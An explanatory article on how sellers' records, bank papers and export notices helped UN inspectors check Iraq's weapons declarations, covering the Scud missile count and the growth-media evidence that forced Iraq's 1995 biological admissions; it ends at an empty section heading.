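# Supplier and export records in weapons verification, from Iraq to the A.Q. Khan network, and what carries over to AI hardware

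## How a seller's records can check a buyer's declaration

Weapons verification means checking whether a state has told the truth about its weapons. It usually starts with a declaration, in which the state formally tells inspectors what it holds, has made or has bought. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find by visiting the listed sites, counting missiles or shells, taking samples and interviewing staff.

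Inspectors work inside a country whose government controls the buildings, the people and the files. A government with something to hide can move it, burn the papers or coach the witnesses. But few states build weapons entirely from parts made at home. If the state bought machine tools, chemicals or engines abroad, a foreign firm has the contract, a bank has the payment order and a customs office may have an export form. Supplier records are the documents about a sale held by the seller, its bank, its shipper or its government, and the buyer cannot easily reach them.

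UN inspectors relied heavily on sellers' records in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material and plants are used peacefully, later used such records to trace the secret nuclear trade of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. Governments that adopt the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's IAEA safeguards agreement, also report their exports of certain nuclear equipment to the Agency. Accelerators, the chips specialised for training and running AI models, now raise a similar problem because some governments bar their sale to certain buyers, and a barred buyer has little reason to declare the ones it obtained.

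### Correctness, completeness and material balance

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it says is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. In IAEA practice, a declaration is correct if the state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and complete if the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

It is much harder to check that a declaration is complete than to check the items it lists. Iraq made its first declaration on 18 April 1991 to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the body in charge of its chemical, biological and missile disarmament. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme. Inspectors could count the missiles at the declared sites, but that could not rule out missiles elsewhere,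 and they had no declared biological sites to visit. Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme only in 1995.

A material balance is one way to look for what is absent. It sets everything a state acquired against everything it used, destroyed or still holds:

missing = acquired − (used + destroyed + still held)

Suppose that a state has bought a type of valve abroad and makes none at home. The figures below are invented.

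| Valves | State's own figures | With the seller's figure for purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 100 | 130 |
| Used up | 60 | 60 |
| Destroyed | 25 | 25 |
| Still held | 15 | 15 |
| Missing | 0 | 30 |

The state's own figures balance, but they would do so whatever the state had hidden, because it chose all four numbers. The seller's figure replaces one of them with a number the state did not choose. The 30 missing valves may be in a warehouse, may have broken in use without anyone recording it, or may never have arrived. Inspectors now know how many valves to ask about, but not what happened to them.

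A seller can correct only the first line of such a sum. In July 1998, UNSCOM inspectors found an Iraqi document on the munitions that Iraq had used in the 1980s. According to UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), the document's figures implied that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. This invalidated the starting point for UNSCOM's count of the weapons left in 1991, and no foreign supplier could have provided the correction. UNSCOM also warned that many of its balances relied on totals that Iraq had declared and UNSCOM had not always verified. It gave no balance for biological weapons because neither side of the sum had a firm basis.

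### Who inspected Iraq

UN Security Council *Resolution 687* of 3 April 1991 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any nuclear weapons or material usable in them. Iraq also had to declare components and research and production facilities.

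The Council assigned the chemical, biological and missile checks to UNSCOM and the nuclear checks to the IAEA, with UNSCOM's help. The IAEA had already inspected nuclear sites in Iraq before the war under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from both bodies could visit the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM designated. The IAEA began inspections in May 1991 and UNSCOM in June.

Those early visits showed that Iraq had left out relevant items, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). On 15 August, the UN Security Council responded with *Resolution 707* (1991), which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of the weapons programmes, unrestricted access to sites and records, and prompt answers to every question from the inspectors. Iraq did not accept those terms until 1992.

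In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inherited its tasks and archives. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. After the inspectors withdrew, UNMOVIC's staff kept working through the files, and much of the public record of Iraq's purchases comes from that later work.

Iraq always had the duty to disclose, and inspectors had to verify what it disclosed. In August 1998, Iraq tried to reverse this by insisting that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had prohibited items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM objected that this would make serious errors likely, because Iraq controlled access to the most basic information. Since the legal duty to disclose lay on Iraq, inspectors could reject a declaration that didn't match supplier records without first finding the missing goods.

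The inspectors had good reason to want evidence from outside Iraq. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996), by the former UNSCOM inspector Jonathan Tucker, describes how Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and admitted roughly that much, until Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. Two weeks before the first biological team reached the laboratory at Salman Pak, Iraq tore down several buildings there, bulldozed the site and burned reams of documents. The UN agencies eventually stopped revealing everything they knew. A foreign company's files were useful because Iraq could not burn them or be sure whether the inspectors had read them.

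### What one purchase leaves behind

The UNMOVIC summary includes a chart of how Iraq bought goods for its weapons programmes up to the mid-1980s. A programme sent a request to a procurement branch, which issued a tender. A foreign firm made an offer, and the two sides signed a contract. An Iraqi bank then opened a letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller on receipt of the shipping documents, and a bank abroad handled the seller's side. A shipping company carried the goods to the Iraqi border.

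Each step of a purchase leaves records in a different place. The seller keeps the tender, its offer and the contract. The foreign bank has the letter of credit and the shipping documents presented for payment. The carrier has a copy of the bill of lading (its receipt for the cargo), and customs offices in the exporting country and along the route may have their own forms. The buyer can destroy its own copies, but it would need the help of several firms and governments to destroy the rest.

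UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) defines procurement data as the "information, documents and records relating to specific actions taken by Iraq" to acquire items and materials. The definition covers everything from the first talks with possible suppliers to the end user's certificate of final delivery, including notes of meetings, tenders, offers, contracts, insurance papers, bills of lading, customs documents, bank accounts, letters of credit and money transfers. This breadth is useful because a contract shows what the parties agreed, while a material balance requires evidence of what arrived.

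Inspectors obtained procurement data from eight sources:

- governments of former supplier countries, the major source at the start of the work and a check on the completeness of Iraq's declarations
- the suppliers themselves, both firms and individuals, who knew what Iraq had asked for, in what quantities and with what special adaptations
- information that UN member states had collected on their own, including details of contacts among Iraqi agencies, middlemen and sellers
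- Iraq's declarations
- markings on goods found during inspections, such as brands, serial numbers, labels and the shipping marks on crates, which often contained a code for the end user
- searches for documents in Iraqi ministries, agencies and companies
- bank branches in Iraq, where codes on accounts, contracts and letters of credit identified the organisation that had paid
- interviews with Iraqi staff, from senior managers to the truck drivers who moved the goods.

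Five of the eight sources were inside Iraq, but they often led inspectors to suppliers abroad. For example, the packaging on one item led them to the firm that had sold Iraq bacterial growth media. The list also includes Iraq's own declarations, even though the inspectors were checking those declarations. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq knew the inspectors had information from some suppliers but did not know how much, so in many cases it named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

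One supplier's quantities and serial numbers were critical to counting Iraq's imported missiles. Data from chemical suppliers helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of process equipment that Iraq had bought for its chemical weapons programme and never declared. The method depended on cooperation from foreign suppliers and their governments, and some would not disclose what they had sold. Outsiders cannot repeat the checks, because UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a longer version of the same account, deliberately omits the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals.

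A seller's file can also be genuine and still mislead. Once exporting countries began to license sensitive goods in the mid-1980s, Iraq relied more on brokers in third countries and on front companies, which buy on behalf of a hidden customer. Some sales went through on false end-user certificates, in which the buyer signs a statement of who will use the goods and for what. Iraq bought several hundred tons of one key chemical this way. An honest seller would have a complete record of a sale to somebody other than Iraq, and the seller's government could search the files for "Iraq" and find nothing. Iraq also paid some brokers in cash, which avoided much of the paper trail.

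The longer chains needed separate bank accounts at each stage and made the goods significantly more expensive for Iraq. Each extra broker, bank and freight handler presumably kept records too, but inspectors had to find these parties before they could use the records.

### How much Iraq bought abroad

Iraq suited this method unusually well because it imported so much. UNMOVIC established that more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major technology, equipment and materials that Iraq used directly in its chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks outside Iraq took part in the transactions, and dozens of trans-shipment companies helped deliver the goods. These figures exclude the nuclear programme, which was the IAEA's responsibility.

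The chemical programme depended most heavily on imports. Iraq imported about 95 per cent of its precursor chemicals (the ingredients of chemical warfare agents) and the vast majority of its processing equipment. One foreign company sold it assemblies for 50,000 artillery shells and 25,000 rockets. Another sold it 35,000 similar shells. A third sold it 22,000 rockets, then about 6,500 more with warheads designed for the nerve agent sarin.

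If suppliers provided about 95 per cent of Iraq's precursors, a full set of their records would leave only about 5 per cent that inspectors could check only against Iraq's own account. Inspectors never had a full set, so this is what the method could do in principle. It could verify less where Iraq had bought the means of production. For instance, Iraq made its own artillery and bomb casings on imported equipment, and the sales record for a machine does not show how many casings it made.

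The biological programme was even harder to check against sellers' records. Because of import difficulties in the late 1980s, it took much of its production equipment, which had both civilian and weapons uses, from Iraqi facilities that had earlier bought it for legitimate purposes. The sales papers would have accurately shown an ordinary civilian purchase. Only a visit could establish where the equipment had gone since.

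Iraq's purchases before the mid-1980s were probably easier for inspectors to trace than its later ones, provided that the sellers kept their files. Until then there were no international controls on exports of missile technology or of dual-use chemical and biological goods, so Iraqi buyers mostly dealt with sellers directly and had little need for false names.

### Records, notices and seizures

Inspectors learned about Iraq's pre-1990 purchases mainly from records they obtained afterward. Such records can cover many years and provide the totals needed for a material balance. But they come too late to stop a delivery, and they are available only if the seller kept them and is willing to share them.

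An exporting government can also send inspectors a notice when goods leave. In 1996 the Security Council approved such a system for dual-use goods bound for Iraq, and a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA ran it. Supplier governments and Iraq were each to report the same trade, so inspectors could compare the two reports and then check how Iraq was using the goods. Notices keep an inventory up to date, but they do not help when a seller fails to report or does not know where the goods will end up.

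Sometimes a government learns of a suspect cargo in time to stop it, often from a tip. In an early example, a foreigner under contract to several Iraqi missile establishments bought missile guidance parts between 1993 and 1995 and shipped them to a third country through a chain of private companies. That country's authorities intercepted one shipment on its way to Iraq, and later handed the UN missile parts from previous deliveries. UNMOVIC does not mention what alerted the authorities. A seizure gives inspectors the goods and a fresh trail to the people who sent them, but it covers only the intercepted cargo, and in this case the buyer had already made other deliveries.

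## Iraq's 819 imported missiles

Inspectors came closer to a complete count of Iraq's long-range missiles than of its chemical or biological weapons, largely because the foreign seller shared its data. Iraq bought 819 Scud-B missiles, ballistic missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres. Deliveries began in 1974 and ended by 1988. From 1987, Iraqi engineers converted over half of the missiles into the Al Hussein, which could fly about 650 kilometres. Resolution 687 banned both types.

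In April 1991 Iraq decided to keep two-thirds of its operational missiles and declared only the rest. In March 1992 it admitted this and said it had destroyed the hidden missiles in secret. The resolution required UN supervision of any destruction, so Iraq had breached it. Inspectors had to use scrap metal and paperwork to work out what had happened to each missile.

### The balance line by line

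UNSCOM set out its missile balance in January 1999, in an appendix to its *Disarmament* report.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq used them before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraq's documents |
| Iraq fired them in the Iran–Iraq war, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraq's documents; independent sources confirmed some firings |
| Iraq used them in tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraq's documents; independent sources confirmed a number of the firings |
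| Iraq fired them in the Gulf War, January–March 1991 | 93 | Iraq's documents; independent sources confirmed nearly all firings |
| Iraq destroyed them under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Iraq destroyed them in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraq's documents; laboratories identified engine remnants from 83 |
| Total | 819 | The supplier's data on deliveries |

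The lines add up to 819, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Only the eight missiles from before 1980 rested on Iraq's documents alone. The line for the Iran–Iraq war matters far more, because it covers 63 per cent of the missiles and independent sources confirmed only part of it, mostly for the "War of the Cities" in early 1988. UNSCOM did not name those sources. If Iraq had overstated its earlier firings by ten, it could have kept ten missiles and the total would still have been 819.

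Inspectors had physical evidence for 131 of the 819 missiles, about 16 per cent. They watched Iraq destroy 48 and later identified the remains of another 83.

### What the supplier provided

The supplier gave UNSCOM data on its missile deliveries and the serial numbers of engines and other components. The delivery data established how many missiles Iraq had to account for. Inspectors could use the serial numbers to match a piece of scrap to a particular missile.

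This works only if the list of sellers is complete. If a second country had sold Iraq Scuds, they would not have appeared on the known supplier's list, and the accounting would still have balanced. UNSCOM had heard reports of other suppliers but found no evidence to confirm them.

The supplier also confirmed that it had sold eleven mobile launchers, ten for combat and one for training. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the training launcher and identified remains of the other ten. Iraq had also bought ten heavy trailers suitable for making launchers, a number their seller confirmed. Iraq converted six of them. Inspectors saw three of the remaining four, and Iraq said the last one had been stolen. UNMOVIC (2003) was still asking for that trailer in March 2003.

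### Matching the engines

At a December 1996 meeting in Baghdad, UNSCOM's experts showed that none of several analyses of Iraq's information brought the missile balance to zero. In February 1997, UNSCOM and Iraq cross-checked serial numbers and other data so that both would start from the same figures, as UNSCOM (1997) reported to the Security Council that April.

By then inspectors had dug up remnants of the missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, but Iraq refused to let the remnants leave the country. According to Acamedia's *Iraq Threatens To Ban Weapons Inspections* (1997), a digest of press reports, UNSCOM wanted laboratory tests to determine whether the parts were substitutes for the original Soviet engines. The suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had been making its own Scud-type engines and could have blown those up while keeping the imports.

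Iraq asked for its own staff to take part in the analysis, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, refused. Iraq agreed to release the remnants on 23 February 1997, after the President of the Security Council called on it to do so. France, Russia and the United States provided laboratories. By October the analysis had identified remnants of engines from 83 of the 85 missiles, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997).

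UNSCOM described the evidence for these missiles as "a key numbered component of an engine". A Scud has one engine, so each engine inspectors matched to the supplier's list accounted for one missile. They counted two fragments with the same number as one engine. A home-made engine would not appear on the list, but Iraq could in principle have stamped a false number on one, which is presumably one reason UNSCOM also wanted laboratories to examine the metal.

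With 83 of the 85 identified, UNSCOM could account for 817 of the 819 missiles. Its members said at an emergency session in November 1997 that they were satisfied with that figure. Only nine months earlier, the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997) had reported a belief that Iraq's operational missile force was larger and more capable than previously thought.

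UNMOVIC later reopened part of the count. Iraq said it had used 14 Scuds as targets while developing a missile interceptor, and it had some documents to support this. UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have used valuable combat missiles this way, and outside data confirmed very few of the launches. It therefore could not rule out that Iraq had kept some of them. It asked for videotapes and tracking data as evidence of the flights. The supplier's list could not resolve the question, because nobody disputed that Iraq had bought the 14 missiles.

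### Warheads and propellant

Iraq received 819 combat warheads with the missiles and declared another 121 that it had made or begun to make. Its declared figures for the imported warheads also add up to exactly 819. But after surveying and excavating every declared site, inspectors still had not found remains of about 25 imported and 25 Iraqi-made warheads.

Iraq could fit either imported or home-made warheads to its missiles. It provided no documents on the warheads it fired in the Gulf War, and UNSCOM could not establish which of them were imported. A missing imported warhead might have been fired in 1991 in place of a home-made one. The seller's total was still correct, but UNSCOM could no longer use it to work out how many imported warheads should have been left.

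The number of home-made warheads was also uncertain. International experts who met Iraqi officials in February 1998 concluded that production and acquisition records were the best way to establish it, but Iraq did not supply any. Iraq proposed a ceiling based on the number of metal rings it had imported, a key part of a warhead's structure. This was sensible because a state cannot make more warheads than it has rings for. But Iraq itself had declared the number of rings, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (2008), which reproduces an UNSCOM briefing from about 1998.

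According to the same briefing, in 1992 Iraq planted pieces of conventional warheads at sites where it claimed to have destroyed 45 "special" warheads, which were built to carry chemical or biological agents. It admitted this only years later. Inspectors eventually identified remains of 43 to 45 special warheads, but Iraq had supported its account of them with false evidence until early 1998.

Propellant was harder still to count, because a liquid has no serial number. Iraq declared that it had imported 818 tonnes of main fuel and 2,895 tonnes of oxidiser, which supplies the oxygen that the fuel needs to burn. It provided no documents for either figure, and UNSCOM cited no supplier's data for them. The balances were as follows:

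| Tonnes | Main fuel | Oxidiser |
|---|---|---|
| Imported, by Iraq's account | 818 | 2,895 |
| Used in launches and engine tests | 661 | 2,436 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision | 20 | 52 |
| Destroyed in secret, by Iraq's account | 137 | 407 |

UNSCOM calculated the amount used based on the missiles' technical needs, so the figure depended on the missile count. No documents supported the last line, which comes to 544 tonnes. Iraq first said that the tanks at the destruction site had been empty, and later that nearly half of them had been full.

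The propellant's fuel and oxidiser worked only in Scud-type missiles, so a hidden stock would have suggested hidden missiles. Iraq argued in 1998 that any remaining propellant would have passed its storage life, but UNMOVIC investigated and judged that it would still be usable. UNMOVIC also asked for two inventory diaries from the time of the destruction, which Iraq said it did not have.

### The missiles Iraq said it had built itself

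In late 1995, Iraq gave UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed in secret. Besides the 85 imports, the inventory listed seven that Iraq had made itself. Iraq said these were training missiles, or just engines, that it had given to the army. Inspectors recovered thousands of pieces of the imported missiles but no part of these seven. Iraq then said it had secretly removed them from the debris.

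Foreign suppliers' records could not show how many missiles Iraq had built itself, if any. Iraq had planned in 1988 to produce 1,000, but it maintained that it had not completed an operational one by January 1991. Home production weakened the balance because it added missiles that no supplier's list covered and gave Iraq parts that it could pass off as the remains of imported missiles.

Inspectors could still check some of Iraq's claims against records of imported parts. Iraq said it could not make turbo-pumps, which feed propellant into the engine, and had ordered 305 from one foreign company. UNSCOM obtained the order and delivery figures directly from that company. Iraq said that it had received 34 pumps and that the manufacturer had kept a 35th after a test, but documents showed that all 35 had reached Iraq. UNSCOM also had documents proving that two pumps arrived six months after the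 date Iraq gave for using them in engine tests.

If each engine needs one pump and no other company sold Iraq any, 35 pumps would allow at most 35 engines. Iraq said it had used 14 pumps in tests, which would leave 21. It declared that it had destroyed the rest and melted nearly all of the metal, but the ingots it presented contained traces of only three pumps. The limit of 35 is also uncertain because UNSCOM could not verify every foreign delivery of engine parts. Iraq had also imported pump components, but said it had failed to assemble a complete pump from them.

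No such limit existed for parts that Iraq made itself. Iraq declared about 80 combustion chambers and said it had rejected 54 to 57 of them for poor quality. That range was an estimate based on expected production, with no documents or physical evidence to support it.

UNSCOM then tried to count these parts from the scrap. In September 1997, it excavated a site at Al Alam, near Tikrit, where Iraq said it had destroyed nine truckloads of missile components. A single 12-ton vehicle carried away everything the team found. The remains accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the major engine components Iraq had declared destroyed there. Iraq responded that it had secretly dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them in foundries. Inspectors later examined 91 ingots and found evidence of engine parts in only 24. When the metal again fell short, Iraq said it had thrown some parts into rivers.

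UNSCOM eventually gave up on a count and asked international experts what Iraq had been capable of making. In July 1998 they judged that Iraq could assemble a limited number of Scud-type engines by the end of 1990. In February 2003 Iraq offered UNMOVIC metal fragments that it said came from its home-made engines. It had withheld them from UNSCOM because it objected to tests outside Iraq. UNMOVIC's inspectors left the country the following month.

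### Iraq's own file of serial numbers

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. It recovered an Iraqi Scud file that the UN had reportedly never seen. Iraqi officials had most likely prepared the file for technical meetings with UNSCOM in early 1998. The group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* reproduces the file's list of all 819 serial numbers, with the year of delivery and the fate of each missile.

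The file contains one account headed "Declaration", with the figures Iraq gave the UN, and another headed "Facts". An Iraqi engineer told the Survey Group that the "Facts" account was the most accurate. Officials had apparently based the declaration of secret destruction on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and others who said they had seen the missiles, and had not matched serial numbers. The Survey Group considered this method prone to error.

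A count of the entries in the Iraq Survey Group's list gives totals close to UNSCOM's:

| Fate of the missiles | UNSCOM, 1999 | Iraqi file |
|---|---|---|
| Early use or return | 8 | 8 |
| Iran–Iraq war | 516 | 516 |
| Tests | 69 | 65 |
| Gulf War | 93 | 93 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 48 | 48 |
| Destroyed in secret | 85 | 86 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 3 |

The file includes details missing from UNSCOM's table. It records that Iraq used only six of the eight early missiles for training and returned the other two to the Soviet Union, and it gives a serial number for each of the 516 missiles listed for the Iran–Iraq war. The file is still Iraq's own record, so it cannot replace independent confirmation. But it is more persuasive than the declaration because it tracks missiles by serial number and its total is 816 rather than 819, although officials could have made the numbers match.

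Other evidence suggests Iraq had no large hidden stock. A US commission on intelligence concluded that American agencies were wrong to believe Iraq had preserved its Scud force, according to excerpts in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005).

The Survey Group concluded, however, that nobody had ever fully reconciled the imported and home-made warheads that Iraq and UNSCOM destroyed. An Iraqi document from December 1997 listed 87 imported and six home-made warheads as fired in the Gulf War, whereas Iraq's formal declarations listed 88 and five. The Survey Group thought the document was a factual account of the 819 imports but could not verify it.

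The file also accounts for one of the three missing missiles. Iraqi engineers had apparently replaced an engine before a flight test in December 1990, but an engineer's diary listed the original engine as the one used. Laboratory analysis showed that the original engine, found in the debris, had never been fired. The engine of missile 853667 had flown in its place. An engine's serial number therefore reliably identifies a missile only if someone has recorded any engine swaps.

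The fate of the other two missiles is less certain. In 1992, the warhead linked to missile 853648 turned up in the debris under a different number, but a recheck in 1996 failed to find it. The only trace of missile 866417 was a nozzle with a partly illegible number, also found in 1992 and missing in 1996. Neither of the two most likely readings of that number matched a missile Iraq had received. The Survey Group judged the accounting for both missiles still incomplete. They may be the same two that UNSCOM could not find among the 85, but the Survey Group does not make that connection.

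## Iraq's bacterial growth media

Laboratories grow bacteria in or on nutrients called growth media. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, while vaccine makers and states that produce bacteria for weapons use large amounts. Like missile propellant, growth media have no serial numbers and are used up. UNSCOM never accounted for all the media Iraq had bought, but in 1995 it used records of the purchases to discredit Iraq's claim that it had never made biological agents for weapons.

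### Four years without proof

According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, after its denial in April 1991 Iraq cleaned its production sites, removed documents, renovated buildings and prepared cover stories before the first UN biological team arrived that August. Iraq told the team about a military research programme at Salman Pak, near Baghdad. It later declared that the programme had employed ten people and produced ten research papers.

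UN member states gave the inspectors the locations of suspect sites, some with supposed underground structures. Inspectors found no link to the biological programme at any of the sites they visited on these tips. None of the tips concerned Al Hakam, the remote desert plant that housed Iraq's main production lines. Iraq itself had declared Al Hakam as a civilian plant.

Inspectors who visited Al Hakam in September 1991 were suspicious of its air defences, its bunker-style buildings and the weak economic case for its declared product, protein for animal feed. But laboratory tests of samples from its equipment found no biological agents. The plant also lacked the safety measures the inspectors expected at a site handling dangerous germs. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination. UNSCOM made one limited inspection of the plant in 1992 and another in 1993.

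Terence Taylor, a former UNSCOM staff member, recalled in 1996 that UNSCOM eventually visited nearly 80 sites, including breweries and dairies. In *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, Taylor says several years of this work produced little hard evidence.

### Asking other governments

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had collected. According to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for equipment and growth media as part of this review, which strengthened suspicions about Al Hakam. The microbiologist Richard Spertzel spent five weeks in New York reading the files. Using these files and interviews with Iraqi officials, UNSCOM was able to send governments specific questions about their exports, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inability to Trace Anthrax Poses Large Security Threat, Experts Say*.

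UNSCOM had also identified a secretive Iraqi purchasing office, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division. It bought goods for the Technical Research Centre, which was responsible for Iraq's military biological programme. In December 1994 UNSCOM wrote to "a handful of nations" to ask about sales of biological materials to Iraq, according to JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998), a news agency's summary of a New York Times investigation. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* describes a broader request by UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to all UN member states for export records on dual-use equipment. UNSCOM may have made both requests.

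According to intelligence experts cited by the New York Times, Israel replied with copies of documents on the British company Oxoid's sale of 10 tons of growth media to Iraq in the 1980s. UNMOVIC (2003) credits information from "former suppliers". Both accounts could be true, since an intelligence service could have obtained a seller's papers and passed them on. UNMOVIC does not name the company that inspectors traced through packaging found in Iraq, so it is unclear whether it was Oxoid.

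The New York Times reported in February 1998 that the UNSCOM inspector Rod Barton went to Baghdad in January 1995 with only two sheets of paper on the sale of about 10 tons of growth media. He laid them in front of four Iraqi generals and scientists and asked whether they helped refresh their memories. "They went ashen," he recalled. The law professor Francis Boyle reposted part of the article to a mailing list in *Manufacturing Consent* (Boyle 1998), where he attacked its writers and called it propaganda for war.

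Barton called this a bluff, since the papers did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. But the Iraqis could not tell whether he had other documents. The 10 tons turned out to be about a quarter of what Iraq had imported in 1988.

### The argument of April 1995

UNSCOM presented its case to the Security Council on 10 April 1995 in its *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*. By then Iraq had acknowledged that the import division bought very large quantities of growth media in 1988, but said the purchase was made on behalf of the Ministry of Health for hospital diagnostic laboratories. UNSCOM compared the purchase with what hospitals needed.

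| | Hospitals | The 1988 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year, according to Iraq | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | Normally 0.1–1 kg | Drums of 25–100 kg |
| Types of media | A range of types | A select few, without those that hospitals use most often |
| Buyer | The Ministry of Health's own import division | The purchasing arm of the Technical Research Centre |

At 200 kg a year, hospitals would have needed about 195 years to use 39,000 kg. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years. In that time the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kg, less than 3 per cent of the purchase.

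The packaging also did not suit hospitals. A diagnostic test needs very little medium, which deteriorates quickly once opened, so suppliers normally sell it to hospitals in small packs. Even the smallest drum in the 1988 purchase held 25 times as much as the largest normal pack. Drums of this size suited large-scale production, and the types of medium Iraq had chosen were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism. Iraq had already admitted to military research on both.

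Iraq explained the quantity and the packaging as a one-time mistake. UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more growth media in 1989 and 1990, and found evidence in Iraq of additional supplies in large packages. The Ministry of Health had also continued to buy small quantities through its own import division. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the Technical Research Centre's buyers had bought 2¼ tons of the same media. A ministry that had just received tons of a product by mistake would have had little reason to order more.

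UNSCOM's argument depended on the use that Iraq had claimed for the media. UNSCOM acknowledged that the same types of media could also be used to make vaccines on a large scale. If Iraq had said the media were for a vaccine factory, 39 tonnes might have been plausible, and inspectors would have had to check the factory's output instead. But Iraq said they were for hospitals, which needed very little, and its own declarations showed how little. UNSCOM therefore did not need an independent estimate of hospital consumption to show that Iraq's account failed.

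UNSCOM concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to produce agents for biological weapons. It could use the sales figures to rule out Iraq's explanation, but not to identify what Iraq had made.

### Riots and "recreated" documents

Inspectors had found about 22 tonnes of the 1988 media in storage in Iraq, so about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said that it had sent the missing media to hospitals in 1989, in the original packages, and that rioters had destroyed all of them after the Gulf War, along with the records of distribution, storage and use.

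The story explained both the missing media and the missing paperwork, and inspectors could hardly disprove that riots had occurred. But Iraq said it had sent no media to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, so by its account rioters later destroyed the media in every region that received any. Iraq never replaced the stocks these hospitals had supposedly lost, although it still had tonnes of the same media in good condition.

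Iraq first gave UNSCOM documents meant to prove that a Ministry of Health store had received the media and sent part of them to regional health centres. It later admitted that officials had "recreated" these documents, and claimed that the originals had been destroyed, misplaced or lost. Taylor calls the paper trail forged. Iraq could produce such documents because it controlled the ministry and the health centres.

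Foreign firms also told UNSCOM about deals that never went through. One potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent anthrax strains suited to weapons, though Iraq denied it. Another reported an order for an air filtration system for a laboratory building at Al Hakam. Iraq denied that too, and when inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, it said that particular page was lost. A material balance would leave out failed orders because nothing arrived, but they can still be evidence of what the buyer wanted to do.

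### The two admissions

By March 1995 at least two members of the Security Council had begun to press for an end to trade sanctions on Iraq. According to Taylor, the growth media evidence convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

Iraq nevertheless submitted another declaration that March that described the programme as small and defensive. It differed so much from what UNSCOM knew that UNSCOM saw no point in trying to verify it. When Ekéus visited Baghdad at the end of May, Iraq refused even to meet the biological experts who came with him. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz said that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if it saw progress towards ending its isolation. He wanted UNSCOM to declare the chemical and missile files closed, and the IAEA to do the same for the nuclear file.

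UNSCOM reported in June 1995 that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was complete. Aziz cited the positive parts of that report when he announced that Iraq would now discuss the biological programme. On 1 July, in a short oral presentation, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It denied putting agents into bombs, warheads or other weapons.

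A draft declaration followed later that month. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (October 1995) records a strong suspicion that Iraq had manipulated its figures for agent production and growth media to make them appear to account for the missing tonnes. UNSCOM had published its own figures in April, so Iraq knew the total its new account had to reach. Once it admitted to producing agents, it could choose production figures that used up the right amount of media. UNSCOM's experts advised against submitting the draft, but Iraq submitted a similar declaration on 4 August.

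That declaration lasted thirteen days. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan, where he received asylum. He had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods. Iraq had threatened to stop all cooperation with the inspectors by 31 August unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions. After Kamel left, it dropped the deadline, invited Ekéus back and blamed Kamel for hiding information from the UN and from senior Iraqi officials.

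On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War. It later put the number of bombs at 157. It also named more agents and sites. On 20 August, after Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document, an Iraqi general directed him to a farm that the general said had belonged to Kamel. Boxes in a locked chicken house there contained more than half a million pages, mostly on the nuclear programme. UNSCOM judged that the biological papers were a fraction of those the biological weapons programme had generated.

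Ekéus met Kamel in Jordan only after leaving Baghdad on 20 August, so Iraq made its second admission before UNSCOM had questioned Kamel. Iraq presumably expected Kamel to reveal the information and wanted to disclose it first.

### How much each source achieved

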